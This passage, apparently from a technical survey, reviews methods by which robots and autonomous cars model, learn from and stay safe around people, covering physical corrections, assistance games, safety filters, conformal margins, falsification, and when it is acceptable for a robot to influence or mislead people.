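The top three planners had collision rates too close to rank them on safety. A separate test gives better evidence for the adjustable margin. When Wang and colleagues removed it but kept the probing, the collision rate rose from 0.9 to 2.1 per cent. A margin that never adapted gave the lowest collision rate, 0.5 per cent, but increased the average time from 5.6 to 7.9 seconds.

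*Multimodal Belief-Space Covariance Steering with Active Probing and Influence for Interactive Driving* (2026) still uses an entropy term much like Sadigh's to reward gathering information, with a fixed weight that the designer has to set.

### Helping someone while finding out her goal

A robot working with a person has to learn what they want without getting in their way. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2026) studies this in a kitchen where a person and a robot take turns. Only the person knows which of 30 recipes the two are making, and many recipes begin with the same steps.

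Their robot looks for *critical decision points*, states where people with different goals would do different things next. For each state s, it adds up the disagreement between every pair of goals:

M(s) = Σ D(π_i, π_j)

Here π_i gives the probabilities of the person's next action if she has goal i, and D measures how far two such distributions differ. If she might be making either salad or stew, fetching an onion reveals little because both recipes need one. Once all the shared ingredients are on the table, she has to put the kale in either the bowl or the pan, and her choice indicates which dish she is making. The robot can bring this choice forward by doing the shared steps itself, which helps her with either dish.

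In simulation, this method added an average of 0.70 steps to recipes that needed 18.7. A robot that maximised information gain, adapted from Sadigh's method, added 7.02, often because it committed too early to a specific ingredient that turned out to be wrong. Ghose and colleagues also tried the methods on a real arm, with one of the researchers as the cook. Their method added one step to a smoothie recipe and three to a parfait, while the alternatives added between seven and ten.

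The size of the advantage depends on the task. These recipes have many shared steps, but a car trying to merge may have no action that suits both an attentive driver and a distracted one. The method also needs weights chosen by hand, which Ghose and colleagues set to 1 for useful actions and 10 for informative ones. It assumes that people take turns, make no mistakes and never change their goal.

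### People who change, learn about the robot or mislead it

A confident robot can be slow to notice that a person has changed. Suppose the car is 99 per cent sure that the driver is attentive, and she then picks up her phone. If she ignores two nudges, the belief is still 61 per cent. The robot can react faster if, before each update, it allows for a 5 per cent chance that she has switched type:

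b ← 0.95b + 0.05(1 − b)

The belief is then 19 per cent after two ignored nudges. The disadvantage is that the car starts every update at least 5 per cent unsure, so it always has a reason to probe. Hu and Fisac's update allows for such changes, while Sadigh's and Wang's assume that θ stays fixed during the encounter.

A person's goal is harder to track when it changes, because early steps towards the abandoned goal may still look relevant. The robot in *I've Changed My Mind* (2025) keeps several explanations of the person's past actions and checks whether each is plausible for some goal. When it detects a change, it discards the explanations that no longer fit, then helps in ways that encourage the person to take an action that reveals their goal.

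People also learn about the robot. If a car has repeatedly nudged towards a driver without merging, she may stop braking for it. Suppose attentive drivers who have learned this brake only 30 per cent of the time, but the car's model still assumes 90 per cent. When such a driver doesn't brake, which happens 70 per cent of the time, the car wrongly lowers its probability that she is attentive from 50 to 11 per cent. Hu and Fisac leave the robot's effect on a person's hidden state to future work. *Pride and Prejudice* (2026) begins to address this effect by treating a lane change as two-way communication, in which the car learns the driver's preferences and considers what its own movements lead her to believe.

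A driver can also exploit the update. If she knows the car merges only after she brakes, and she would rather go first, she should hold her speed even though she has seen the car, so that she looks like a distracted driver. The best-response model leaves out such strategies.

Ghose and colleagues tested a limited form of concealment with a game of hide-and-seek between two wheeled robots. The seeker showed itself to make the hider flee towards a critical decision point, then moved out of sight and watched where the hider went next. With a researcher steering the hider, the seeker caught it in 27 time steps on average. A seeker that only chased the hider took 51, and one that explored at random took 66. But the hider always followed one of six routes known to the seeker and returned to that route after escaping. It hid its goal but never made a misleading move, so the result provides little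 evidence about people who actively deceive a robot.

### Pushing a robot arm

People can also correct a robot by hand. Suppose an arm is carrying someone's mug high above a table, and she pushes it down because the mug would break if it fell. A standard method called *impedance control* makes the arm behave like a damped spring:

u_R = K(q_R − q) + B(q̇_R − q̇)

Here q is the arm's position, q_R is its planned position, and the dotted symbols are their speeds. K sets the stiffness and B the damping. The arm gives way safely when she pushes it, but when she lets go it returns to the planned path, and she has to push again. Robohub's *Learning robot objectives from physical human interaction* (2018), an article by the researchers who developed an alternative, explains that returning to the path makes sense only if the original objective was right and the push was a disturbance.

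*Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues, 2017) instead treats the push as evidence that the robot's objective was wrong. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) explains that treating a push as a random disturbance amounts to assuming that all pushes are equally likely, whatever the person wants. The factor P(u_H | x, u_R; θ) in the belief update is then the same for every θ, so the belief doesn't change.

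To learn from the push, the robot first estimates the path that the person would have preferred. It bends its planned path ξ_R smoothly in the direction of the push to get a new path ξ_H. It then looks for reward parameters that make the new path better than the old one without straying too far from its current estimate θ̂:

max over θ of θ · (Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R)) − ‖θ − θ̂‖² / 2α

where Φ gives the feature totals along a path. Setting the slope to zero gives the update rule:

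θ̂_new = θ̂ + α(Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R))

If the push lowers the height feature from 0.8 to 0.5 and α is 2, the weight on height falls by 0.6. The robot immediately replans the rest of its movement with the new weights, so it keeps the mug lower after she lets go. It will also keep the mug low over a second table further along, because it has learned a reward and not just a new path.

This robot keeps a single best estimate instead of a full belief, which makes the calculation fast enough to run while the person is pushing. But because it plans as if the estimate were correct, it never acts to gain information.

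### The study of physical corrections

Bajcsy and colleagues tested the method with ten people from Berkeley, all with technical backgrounds. A robot arm with seven joints followed the wrong objective while carrying a cup, and participants had to make it keep the cup upright, carry it closer to the table, or avoid passing over a laptop. They did each task twice with the learning robot and twice with impedance control.

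With the learning robot, participants used less force (F(1, 116) = 86.29) and spent less time pushing (F(1, 116) = 75.52). The arm also came closer to the intended behaviour (F(1, 116) = 21.85). All three differences had p < 0.0001. Participants rated the robots on seven-point scales:

| Statement | Impedance control | Learning |
|---|---|---|
| The robot understood what I wanted | 1.70 | 5.10 |
| It needed little correction | 1.25 | 5.10 |
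| It worked with me | 1.80 | 4.80 |
| Its response was easy to anticipate | 4.90 | 4.70 |

The learning robot was more helpful but not significantly more predictable. One participant said that after a hard push the robot seemed to "fall into another mode".

A robot that learned from pushes was almost certain to have some advantage, because one that always returns to the wrong path needs constant pushing. Bajcsy and colleagues also made the learning problem easy. They told participants what the arm should do and gave its objective only two features, speed and the one the task required it to change, so the arm hardly had to work out which feature a push was meant to correct. They acknowledge that real tasks have more features and that a robot may need to gather information actively to tell which one the person means.

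### Accidental pushes

Moving a jointed arm in exactly one way is hard, so someone who pushes the mug down may also tilt it slightly. If the tilt feature rises by 0.1 and α is 2, the update adds 0.2 to the weight on tilt. A weight of −0.1 would become +0.1, and the robot would prefer to tilt the mug, spilling the coffee.

Losey and colleagues reduce this problem by assuming that the person means to change only one feature at a time. The robot picks the feature that best explains the push and updates only that feature's weight. In their simplified version, this is roughly the feature that changed most. Here the robot would lower the weight on height by 0.6 and leave the weight on tilt unchanged. If she wants to change both, she can correct the tilt with another push. The rule fails when the accidental change is larger than the intended one.

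An accidental push also doesn't help the robot learn what the person wants. The robot could allow for this by including the chance of an accident in the likelihood. Suppose it starts with a 50 per cent belief that she wants the mug lower and a 50 per cent belief that she wants it higher. An intentional push is downward 90 per cent of the time if she wants the mug lower and 10 per cent of the time if she wants it higher, while an accidental push is equally likely to go either way. If no pushes were accidents, a downward push would raise the belief in "lower" to 90 per cent. If 30 per cent of pushes are accidents, it rises to only 78 per cent.

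Several pushes may also serve a single aim. Someone guiding a bag of groceries past an obstacle may first push it away from where she finally wants it. A robot that treated each push as independent might learn from the first one that she wanted the bag further from that place. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) therefore interprets a series of pushes together, allowing for a trade-off between immediate improvement and the person's final aim.

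### Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

The person pushing the arm knows the objective the robot should serve. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan et al., 2016) defines this situation as a game in which both players receive the person's reward, but only she knows its parameters θ. Because she benefits when the robot learns θ, she may have a reason to teach the robot instead of doing what would be best if she were alone.

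In one example, a person and a robot make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple 1 − θ. She goes first and can make two items. The robot can then make either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose her θ is 0.51. If she considered only her own two items, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.02. A robot that expects her to act this way, and initially considers every θ from 0 to 1 equally likely, would infer an average θ of 0.75 and make 90 paperclips, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, her items are worth 0.02 less, but the robot concludes that she is indifferent and makes 50 of each, worth 50, which is 4.1 more than the 90 paperclips.

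Ordinary IRL assumes that a person acts as if no robot were learning from her, so it would misinterpret an action she chose in order to teach. Similarly, if she exaggerates a push on the robot arm to make her point, the update rule can move the weights too far. The driver in the next lane usually has no reason to teach the car anything, so a robot needs to determine whether a person is trying to teach it before it interprets what she does.

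Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that their game reduces to a POMDP, which is much simpler than a general game with hidden information but still hard to solve. *AssistanceZero* (2025) notes that earlier work on such games used around ten or fewer possible reward parameters, and scales to about 10⁴⁰⁰ of them in a Minecraft-like environment. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) considers people who choose actions to teach and robots that interpret those actions accordingly. It reports that full planning is still too slow to use during an interaction, and gives an exact solution for problems where one time step is enough to resolve the robot's uncertainty. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient learning methods for a repeated version of the game, with an approximation factor of 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent of the optimum. It also proves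 that no efficient method can guarantee a better factor if a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is true.

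## Keeping people safe when the model of them is wrong

A robot that relies on people to make way is most dangerous when they don't. In the cutting-in example, the interactive plan did worse than the obstacle plan when the driver held her speed. Updating the belief over θ takes time, and it helps only if one of the candidate drivers resembles the real driver.

Designers usually respond by giving the robot two models of the person. The agent model guides the search for an efficient plan, and a more cautious model limits which plans the robot may carry out:

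max over u_R of R_R(x(0), u_R, u_H*(u_R)), subject to no collision for any u_H in U_safe

U_safe is the set of human actions that the robot must be able to withstand. If it contains only the predicted response u_H*, the cautious model adds no protection. If it contains everything the person could physically do, the robot treats her as a disturbance and may freeze. The designer has to decide which actions to include and what the robot should do if the person takes an action outside the set.

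### Reading β as confidence in the model

Fisac and colleagues let the set grow and shrink during the encounter. Their quadcopter keeps a belief over β, which they interpret as confidence in the model, and updates it by the same rule as for θ after each step the person takes. About ten values of β, spaced on a logarithmic scale, are enough. Between steps, the quadcopter also moves the belief slightly back towards equal probability for every value, so that older observations count for less.

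Suppose a robot considers only β = 0.05 and β = 10, thinks them equally likely, and watches a woman whose goal is five metres ahead. At β = 10 she will almost certainly step straight towards the goal. At β = 0.05 she does so 26 per cent of the time, barely more than if she chose among four directions at random. One direct step raises the probability the robot gives β = 10 to 79 per cent, and three raise it to 98 per cent. If she then steps to the left, which is nearly impossible at β = 10 but has a probability of 25 per cent at β = 0.05, that probability falls below 1 per cent.

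The forecast widens just as fast. The predicted chance that her next step goes left rises from about 0.5 per cent after three direct steps to 25 per cent after the swerve. The quadcopter forecasts further ahead by applying the formula again from every position she might have reached, which gives a probability for each position at each future moment.

The planner rejects any point on a path where the chance of a collision exceeds 1 per cent. In this example, the quadcopter could fly through the space to her left before the swerve but not after it. The planner also allows for the quadcopter straying from its path. An earlier method, FaSTrack, calculates the furthest that wind and inertia can push it off the path, and the planner checks for collisions anywhere within that distance of the path.

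The 1 per cent limit applies to each moment, not to the whole flight. If the risk is 0.8 per cent at each of five moments, the total could be as high as 4 per cent, but the planner counts only the highest single value. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that this can understate the total risk, and rely on replanning to catch a growing risk in time.

A simulated quadcopter flew around replays of 48 recorded walks by 16 people, using either a belief about β that it updated or a fixed β of 0.05 or 10. When people walked straight to a known goal, all three versions did about equally well. When people walked around a coffee spill that the quadcopter could not detect, the updating version almost always kept a safe distance and arrived sooner, while the other two came closer to the person. When people headed for a goal missing from the model, all three kept similar distances, but the updating version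 was several seconds faster. A real quadcopter also flew around a person as a demonstration.

The method assumes that the person does not react to the robot, which is plausible for a small drone that people ignore. The replayed walkers could not react, so the tests don't show what happens when people do. If someone steps aside to let the robot pass, her step fits the model poorly, so the method lowers β and the robot becomes more cautious even though she is cooperating.

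### States from which a person could force a collision

The strictest choice is to put every physically possible action into U_safe and work out where the robot would have no escape. Intent Robotics Lab's *Safety & Uncertainty in Human-Robot Interaction*, a set of lecture slides, presents this as a game between the robot and an adversary. The designer picks a function ℓ(x) that is positive when the two are apart and zero or negative in a collision, and then computes

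V(x) = max over π_R of min over π_H of min over t of ℓ(x(t))

where π_R and π_H are the policies of the robot and the person. V(x) measures how close the two will come if the robot does its best to get away and the person does her best to hit it. Where V is negative, she can force a collision.

In discrete time, a computer can find V by working backwards. It starts with V = ℓ and repeatedly applies

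V(x) ← min{ ℓ(x), max over u_R of min over u_H of V(f(x, u_R, u_H)) }

Each pass adds to the unsafe set the states from which, whatever the robot does, some action by the person leads into that set. Engineers call this *backward reachability*.

Suppose the robot car has just merged ahead of a driver who is going 2 metres per second faster. She can accelerate at up to 3 metres per second squared and the car at up to 2. If she tries to hit the car and both accelerate as hard as they can, the gap shrinks by 2t + t²/2 metres in t seconds, or 6 metres in two seconds. Any gap of up to 6 metres is therefore unsafe over a two-second horizon. A check that ignored the car's ability to speed up would put the limit at 10 metres.

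A *safety filter* compares the current state with this set. Well outside the set, the robot follows its planner. At the boundary, the filter overrides the planner and applies the action that keeps V as high as possible, which here is full acceleration. The guarantee does not depend on the planner's model of the driver, so it holds however wrong that model is.

The guarantee also holds when the robot changes how the person behaves, since U_safe contains every response she could make. But it assumes that the robot starts in a safe state, measures the state accurately and knows the physical limits of both vehicles, and it covers only the calculation's time horizon. The method can also make the robot too cautious. In the slides' example, the robot car swerves away from a merge even though the human driver is yielding. Computing V on a grid also becomes impractical with several people, as it did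 for the strategic planner.

### Guarding only against plausible actions

*Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models* (Tian, Sun et al., 2021) shrinks the unsafe set by leaving out actions that are very unlikely under an agent model.

In the merge, suppose the model predicts that the driver will either hold her speed or brake. The worst case is then that she holds her speed, and the gap shrinks by 2t − t² metres, which is never more than 1 metre. The limit falls from 6 metres to 1, so the car can merge into a much smaller space. But if the gap is 5 metres and she accelerates at 3 metres per second squared, she hits the car after 1.7 seconds, even if the car accelerates fully from the start. Returning to the full set does not help by then, because the car is already inside it.

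To detect a poor fit early, Tian and colleagues have the robot keep a belief over β and over whether the driver is leading or following. At each step the robot samples trajectories she might choose, discards those with a probability of 0.001 or less, and treats the strongest and weakest inputs in the rest as her limits. It then looks up an unsafe set computed in advance for those limits. If she stops behaving as the model predicts, low values of β become more probable, fewer trajectories fall below the cut-off, and her assumed limits widen towards the full range.

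They tested this on simulated drivers, with 20 encounters for each combination in the table. The figures show how often the filter overrode the planner.

| Simulated driver | Roundabout, every action | Roundabout, plausible actions | Highway, every action | Highway, plausible actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the model | 23.3 | 4.7 | 28.3 | 9.2 |
| Follows it noisily | 29.8 | 7.3 | 43.2 | 17.4 |
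| Distracted, ignores the robot | 42.1 | 41.7 | 64.8 | 62.3 |

None of these tests produced a collision, but this is limited evidence of safety. At 95 per cent confidence, 20 runs without a collision are compatible with a true collision rate of up to 14 per cent.

Two further tests at the roundabout show that the filter needs both β and a model of how the driver responds to the robot. When Tian and colleagues removed β, so that the robot always relied on its predictions, it collided with the distracted driver in 25 per cent of encounters. When they kept β but used a model in which the driver ignores the robot, there were no collisions, but the override rate with a cooperative driver was 24.7, about as high as with the full worst case. The filter had treated her cooperation as a poor fit to the model, the same mistake the quadcopter would make with someone who steps aside for it.

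They also replayed 200 encounters between real drivers. The drivers often entered states that the filter would have flagged, even when it considered only the inputs they went on to use. Such a filter would therefore intervene in traffic that people consider normal.

### Margins measured from past errors

A cut-off such as 0.001 means something only if the model's probabilities are roughly right. *Conformal prediction* instead measures how wrong the forecasts have been. The engineer takes N recorded encounters that she did not use to train the forecaster. For each one, she finds the greatest distance between the forecast path ŷ and the true path y:

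s = max over t of ‖ŷ_t − y_t‖

She sorts these errors from smallest to largest and picks the one in position (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the failure rate she will accept. With 99 recordings and α = 0.1, this is the 90th error. If that error is 0.8 metres, the next person will stay within 0.8 metres of her forecast with at least 90 per cent probability, so the planner keeps that much extra distance. This guarantee holds even if the forecaster is poor, but the margin will be larger.

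However, the new encounter must be *exchangeable* with the recordings, meaning that shuffling their order would not change any probabilities. People who crossed in front of a slow car are not exchangeable with people who meet a car that accelerates. The margin itself causes this problem because it changes the robot's plan, which changes how people walk and therefore the margin the robot needs.

Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, demonstrated the failure with a simulated pedestrian who moves away from a car and a forecaster that assumes she won't. With a target of 90 per cent, a margin computed once and then kept contained almost none of her later walks. Measuring it again after each change of plan also failed in the early rounds. Their solution is to enlarge the margin before changing the plan:

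r_new = q + L · ‖u_new − u_old‖

Here q is the margin measured under the old plan, and L is a limit on how far the person's path can shift for each unit of change in the robot's plan. Because the new plan also depends on r_new, the robot has to find the two together. If the plan changes smoothly with the margin and q is no larger than the current margin r, a safe solution is

r_new = (q + κr) / (1 + κ)

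where κ combines the sensitivity of the person to the plan with that of the plan to the margin. In a test with simulated quadcopters, κ was 0.6, the starting margin was 8 metres and the measured error was 1.31 metres, so the next margin was 3.82 metres. It was down to about 1 metre by the fifth update. With the pedestrian, the margin settled near 0.78 metres and coverage stayed on target, whereas the margins that lost coverage were about 0.54 metres.

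These results show that the ordinary guarantee fails, but they don't show that people are hurt as a result. The pedestrian left the forecast region because she was moving away from the car. In the quadcopter test, every method avoided collisions because the other quadcopters had learned to stay clear.

The improved guarantee still holds when the person's behaviour changes, provided that L really limits the change. This is a strong assumption for a merge. If the car moves over slightly earlier, a driver may speed up instead of braking, and her path may shift by many metres. L would have to be very large to allow for this, and so would the margin. The robot also needs a first plan that is known to be safe, and then hundreds of runs with each new plan. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues' proof that the margin settles requires κ to be below one third, so it does not cover their quadcopter test.

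*Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny, 2025) also repeats the calibration as the robot's behaviour changes, and gives conditions under which the process converges. *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (2025) avoids repeated real encounters by simulating how people would respond to each plan and computing the margin from those simulations. This is much faster, but the margin's reliability depends on how closely the simulated people match real ones.

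### A filter with an adjustable margin

Gonzales, Mizuta and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control*, add a measured margin to a filter that is cheap enough to run at every step. It uses a *control barrier function* h, which here is the squared distance between robot and person minus the square of the smallest distance allowed, 1 metre. Leaving aside a small correction for discrete time steps, the robot takes the action closest to its planner's choice that satisfies

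dh/dt + h ≥ 0

The closer the distance is to the limit, the more slowly it may shrink. At 2 metres, h is 3 and the two may approach each other at up to 0.75 metres per second. At 1.5 metres the maximum is 0.42 metres per second, and at 1 metre they may not approach at all.

The closing speed depends on the person's next movement, so the robot can only predict the left-hand side. *Conformal risk control* uses past prediction errors to set a margin λ so that the average amount by which the error exceeds λ stays below a chosen level. The filter then requires the predicted value to be at least λ. With λ = 1, the speed limit at 2 metres drops from 0.75 to 0.5 metres per second. A small neural network adjusts λ to the situation.

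Gonzales and colleagues ran 500 simulated crossings of a crowd with each version:

| Filter | Collisions | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| No margin | 38.8% | 96.4% |
| Fixed margin | 10.2% | 31.6% |
| Adjusted margin | 3.0% | 84.8% |

The adjusted margin is clearly the best compromise, but the formal guarantee is weaker than its target of 99 per cent suggests, because it covers only a single time step of a tenth of a second. If failures at different steps were independent, a robot that met the target exactly would go eight seconds without a violation only 45 per cent of the time. The tested robot fell short of the target, which Gonzales and colleagues attribute to errors in the network that sets λ.

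This guarantee does not hold when the robot changes people's behaviour. The researchers trained their model of people on recordings of pedestrians with no robot present, and they acknowledge that the method performs worse if conditions differ from its training data.

### Planning for the least favourable probabilities

Börve and colleagues allow for errors in the estimated probability of each decision a person might make. In their simulation, a robot vehicle and a human driver are each 15 metres from a crossing and travelling at 20 kilometres per hour. The driver will either brake or drive on, and the probability depends on how soon each of them would reach the crossing. The robot estimates this probability from n recorded decisions. It then plans for the least favourable probabilities p that are close enough to its estimate p̂:

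D_KL(p ‖ p̂) ≤ η(n)

D_KL measures how much two sets of probabilities differ, and the limit η(n) shrinks as the recordings accumulate. The method is called *distributionally robust* MPC.

| Planner | Recorded decisions | Expected cost | Robot crosses first | Comes too close |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guards against both decisions equally | None | 188.55 | 1.71% | 0% |
| Distributionally robust | 1,000 | 45.32 | 50.00% | About 0% |
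| Distributionally robust | 1 million | 30.50 | 50.31% | 0.12% |
| Distributionally robust | 1 billion | 24.36 | 55.90% | 1.22% |
| Knows the true probabilities | None | 18.85 | 58.76% | 2.92% |

In the simulation, even a thousand recordings cut the cost to about a quarter of the worst-case planner's, but the mathematical guarantee requires far more data. The researchers prove a lower bound on the chance that the true probabilities lie within the limit. If the engineer accepts a 5 per cent risk that the learning error is larger than expected, this bound is about 90 per cent with a billion recordings and 67 per cent with a million, while a thousand recordings give no guarantee. The researchers suspect their bounds are too conservative.

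The method can account for the robot's influence, because the driver's probabilities depend on both vehicles' positions and speeds. But the guarantee holds on average over situations like those in the recordings, and a robot that plans differently may create other situations. The guarantee also assumes that the designer knows exactly how the driver would brake or drive on, and that the driver has no third option, such as swerving.

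### Searching for failures before deployment

An engineer can also look for dangerous behaviour before the robot meets anyone. In chapter 6 of her dissertation, Sadigh takes the plan u_R* that the controller would choose and searches for the human actions that are worst for it:

min over u_H of R_R(x(0), u_R*, u_H)

Without further limits, this *falsification* would find a crash in almost every scene, because a driver can always ram the car. Sadigh therefore allows only actions that would be optimal under some true reward function R† that is always within δ of the learned reward function, R_H. R† need not be a weighted sum of the same features, or of any features.

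Searching through every such function would be impossible, but she proves that the engineer doesn't have to. The allowed actions are exactly those that satisfy

R_H(x(0), u_R*, u_H) > R_H* − 2δ

where R_H* is the learned reward of the predicted response. If the predicted response scores 10 and δ is 0.5, the search covers every sequence of actions that scores more than 9.

The same numbers illustrate both halves of the proof. Suppose a sequence scores 8.9. Its true value under any allowed R† is below 9.4, while the predicted response is worth more than 9.5, so the driver would never choose the sequence. Suppose instead that a sequence scores 9.2. A reward function that adds 0.45 to this sequence and subtracts 0.45 from all the others stays within δ of the learned one. The sequence is then worth 9.65 and no other is worth more than 9.55, so a driver with this reward would choose it.

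The search can find failures that would never happen, since no real driver is likely to have a reward that singles out one exact sequence of steering and pedal inputs. It also holds the robot's plan fixed, although a robot that replans might avoid some of these crashes. Finding no failure does not prove that the robot is safe either. Sadigh suspects that her search sometimes got stuck in local optima, and a better search might have found a crash at a smaller δ.

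### Estimating δ from comparisons

To find how large δ should be, Sadigh asks a person to choose between pairs of trajectories. The error on a trajectory is Δ = R_H − R†. If the learned reward is 0.3 higher for B than for A but the person prefers A, then the error on B must exceed the error on A by more than 0.3. Each answer shows whether the difference between the two errors, χ = Δ_B − Δ_A, is above or below a known threshold, R_H(B) − R_H(A).

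The algorithm sorts the thresholds and estimates the probability that χ lies below each one. This probability can never fall as the threshold rises. Suppose four answers, in order of threshold, put χ above, below, above and below. Taken separately, they give probabilities of 0, 1, 0 and 1. The middle two are in the wrong order, so the algorithm replaces them with their average, which gives 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1. Sadigh proves that this averaging gives the most likely distribution, and that its running time grows only slightly faster than the number of questions. The engineer then sets 2δ to a value that |χ| rarely exceeds.

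Sadigh used 100 questions to choose δ = 0.1, and tried the search on two simulated scenes:

| Scene | Smallest δ that produced a collision | Result at δ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Lane change | 0.11 | No collision |
| Intersection | 0.025 | Collision |

In both scenes the car was safe if the driver behaved exactly as predicted. The intersection result shows that a modelling error well within the estimated range could cause a crash. The lane change passed by only 0.01, which is not reassuring when the estimate comes from 100 answers. Sadigh describes δ = 0.1 as having a "confidence level of ε = 0.74". If this means 74 per cent confidence, about a quarter of the error differences would still exceed the limit. Under her formal definition, however, ε is the tolerated failure rate, so about three quarters could exceed it.

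The estimate also assumes that the person answers without mistakes, so a careless answer counts as an error in the model and makes δ larger. A more serious problem is that the person chooses between trajectories instead of driving. Sadigh considers stated preferences a reasonable estimate for this purpose, but Basu's participants wanted a car to drive more defensively than they themselves drove, so δ could be too small for the way people drive.

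### Handing control back to a driver

If no controller can meet the specification against everything other drivers might do, the engineer can make the car's assumptions explicit and have it call for help when they fail. Sadigh develops this option in chapter 7 for a car that must follow another without losing sight of it. A third car can always block the view by moving between them.

Her algorithm maps the ways the third car could force a failure. It then finds a set of moves such that no failure is possible if the third car makes none of them. The car drives itself until the third car makes one of these moves, then alerts its driver a fixed number of steps before a failure could follow. The algorithm scores each set by how likely a failure is and how long the driver would have to stay in control, and picks the set with the lowest total score.

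Sadigh cites reaction times of 1 to 2.5 seconds. At 25 metres per second, the car covers 25 to 63 metres in that time, so the warning has to come early. The proof also assumes that the driver takes over within the time allowed and then drives safely.

### Errors outside the model of one person

A missing feature can make falsification fail even though R† may contain features that R_H lacks. The theorem requires δ to bound the error in every situation, but the questions cover only those the engineer thought to include. If no question shows a lorry close behind the driver, δ will not reflect how much less willing she is to brake when there is one. The search will also leave out a distracted driver's actions if they score far below the optimum under every reward close to the learned one.

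Several people can also cause a collision together that none of them would cause alone. Suppose the robot car can escape a driver accelerating behind it by moving into the next lane, and can stay in its own lane if another driver closes the gap there. If both happen at once, the car can't avoid a collision. A search that varies one person's actions at a time will miss this. Neither the quadcopter study nor the falsification experiments included more than one person.

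All these methods also rely on the robot's sensors to locate people. Fisac and colleagues tracked their walkers with a motion-capture system, and Tian and colleagues assume accurate measurements of both cars. The filter can allow for a small error by intervening earlier. If the sensors can overstate the gap by half a metre, it should intervene at a measured gap of 6.5 metres instead of 6. It cannot protect a pedestrian whom the sensors have missed. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs, 2026) lists perfect models of the robot and its environment among the assumptions that do not hold in practice.

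## Deciding what influence on people to allow

A controller with a good model of how people respond can also influence them to serve its objective. In the 2016 experiments, cars slowed drivers down and blocked lanes to make them move over, because the reward included a term for doing so. A robotaxi company could use the same method to shorten its passengers' trips by forcing other drivers to brake. *Courteous Autonomous Cars* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2018) points out that a selfish objective did little harm while cars only kept out of people's way. Once planners account for people's responses, cars begin to cut drivers off, so the designer's choice of objective matters much more.

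The usual reply is that everyone on the road influences everyone else. Sadigh's *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles* gives the example of a lane change, where a car nudges into the next lane and the cars there slow down. A car with an obstacle model also influences other drivers, but its planner does not account for this. In the cutting-in example, the obstacle plan of 0.5 still makes the driver brake by 0.25, and she loses 0.125 points.

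That is true, but it doesn't fully answer the objection, because she loses 0.32 under the interactive plan of 0.8. Without the influence term, the car would choose 0.67 and she would lose 0.22. She loses the other 0.10 only because the car gains by making her brake harder. But a car also needs to predict her response to spare her, since it can't otherwise work out how much she will lose from its merge. The objection is therefore a good reason to change the robot's objective rather than to give it a worse model of people.

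### Side effects, signals, pressure and bluffs

Some influence is more objectionable than the rest, and the amount of braking it causes is not the only reason.

| Influence | While driving | While handing over a mug |
|---|---|---|
| Side effect | A car changes lanes legally, and a faster driver behind has to brake | The person stops typing to take the mug |
| Informing | The car signals and moves steadily towards the gap | The arm turns towards her early, so she knows the mug is for her |
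| Sought for the robot's benefit | The car moves in close so that the driver drops back | The arm stops short to save time, so she has to stretch |
| Misleading | The car signals a merge it will not make, to slow her down | The arm pretends to let go, so she grabs the mug sooner |

The lane change in the first row comes from *Processing of complex traffic scenes for effective steering and collision avoidance*, which notes that the driver behind may be annoyed at being blocked even if she was speeding.

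An engineer can test whether a robot is influencing people for its own benefit by removing the influence term and planning again. If the plan changes, as it does from 0.8 to 0.67, it depended on the person's response. She can detect a bluff by checking whether the person would respond the same way if they knew the robot's real plan. Sadigh's best-response model assumes that the driver does know it, so the planner calculates no benefit from bluffing. A planner that models what the driver believes about the car could find bluffs, unless its designer rules them out. Replanning makes bluffs harder to tell from real plans, because a car that edges over while ready to pull back looks more committed than it is.

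A robot can also influence people for their own good, as when Dragan's handover robot guides people to grasps that will be comfortable later. This is hard to object to if the robot's formula for discomfort is right, but if it is wrong for someone, the robot steers her towards a worse grip and she may never notice.

### Charging the robot for inconvenience

Sun and colleagues add a courtesy term to the robot's objective. Written with rewards instead of their costs, the robot maximises

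R_R − λ · max{0, R_H^alt − R_H}

Here R_H^alt is the reward the driver could have had in some alternative situation, and λ sets how much her loss matters. Sun and colleagues consider three alternatives:

- The robot car is not on the road.
- The robot car does whatever is best for her.
- The robot car carries on as it was.

Without the robot car in the cutting-in example, the driver would hold her speed and score 0. Her loss from a merge is therefore u_R²/2, and the robot's best plan becomes u_R = 2/(2.5 + λ).

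| λ | Plan | Driver's loss | Robot's own reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.32 | −0.20 |
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.16 | −0.27 |
| 1.5 | 0.50 | 0.13 | −0.31 |
| 5 | 0.27 | 0.04 | −0.56 |

Setting λ = 1, which here means adding R_H to the robot's objective, lowers the car's score by about 0.07 points and reduces the person's loss by 0.16. The interactive car needs a λ of 1.5 to be as gentle as the car with the obstacle model.

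In simulated lane changes, Sun and colleagues found that a higher λ made the car leave a larger gap, so the human driver braked less. When her initial speed was slightly higher, the courteous car merged behind her. At an intersection, it waited for her to pass before turning left, whereas the selfish car turned at once and forced her to brake.

The choice of alternative matters most when the person's and the robot's goals conflict. In one simulation, a human driver wants to turn right into the path of a robot car going straight. If the alternative is an absent or fully helpful robot, the courteous car slows down and lets her go first. If the alternative is a robot that carries on as before, she would have had to wait anyway, so making her wait doesn't count as discourteous and the car goes first. This third alternative comes closest to ordinary right of way, but it also means that if a car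 is already driving aggressively, its aggression counts as normal.

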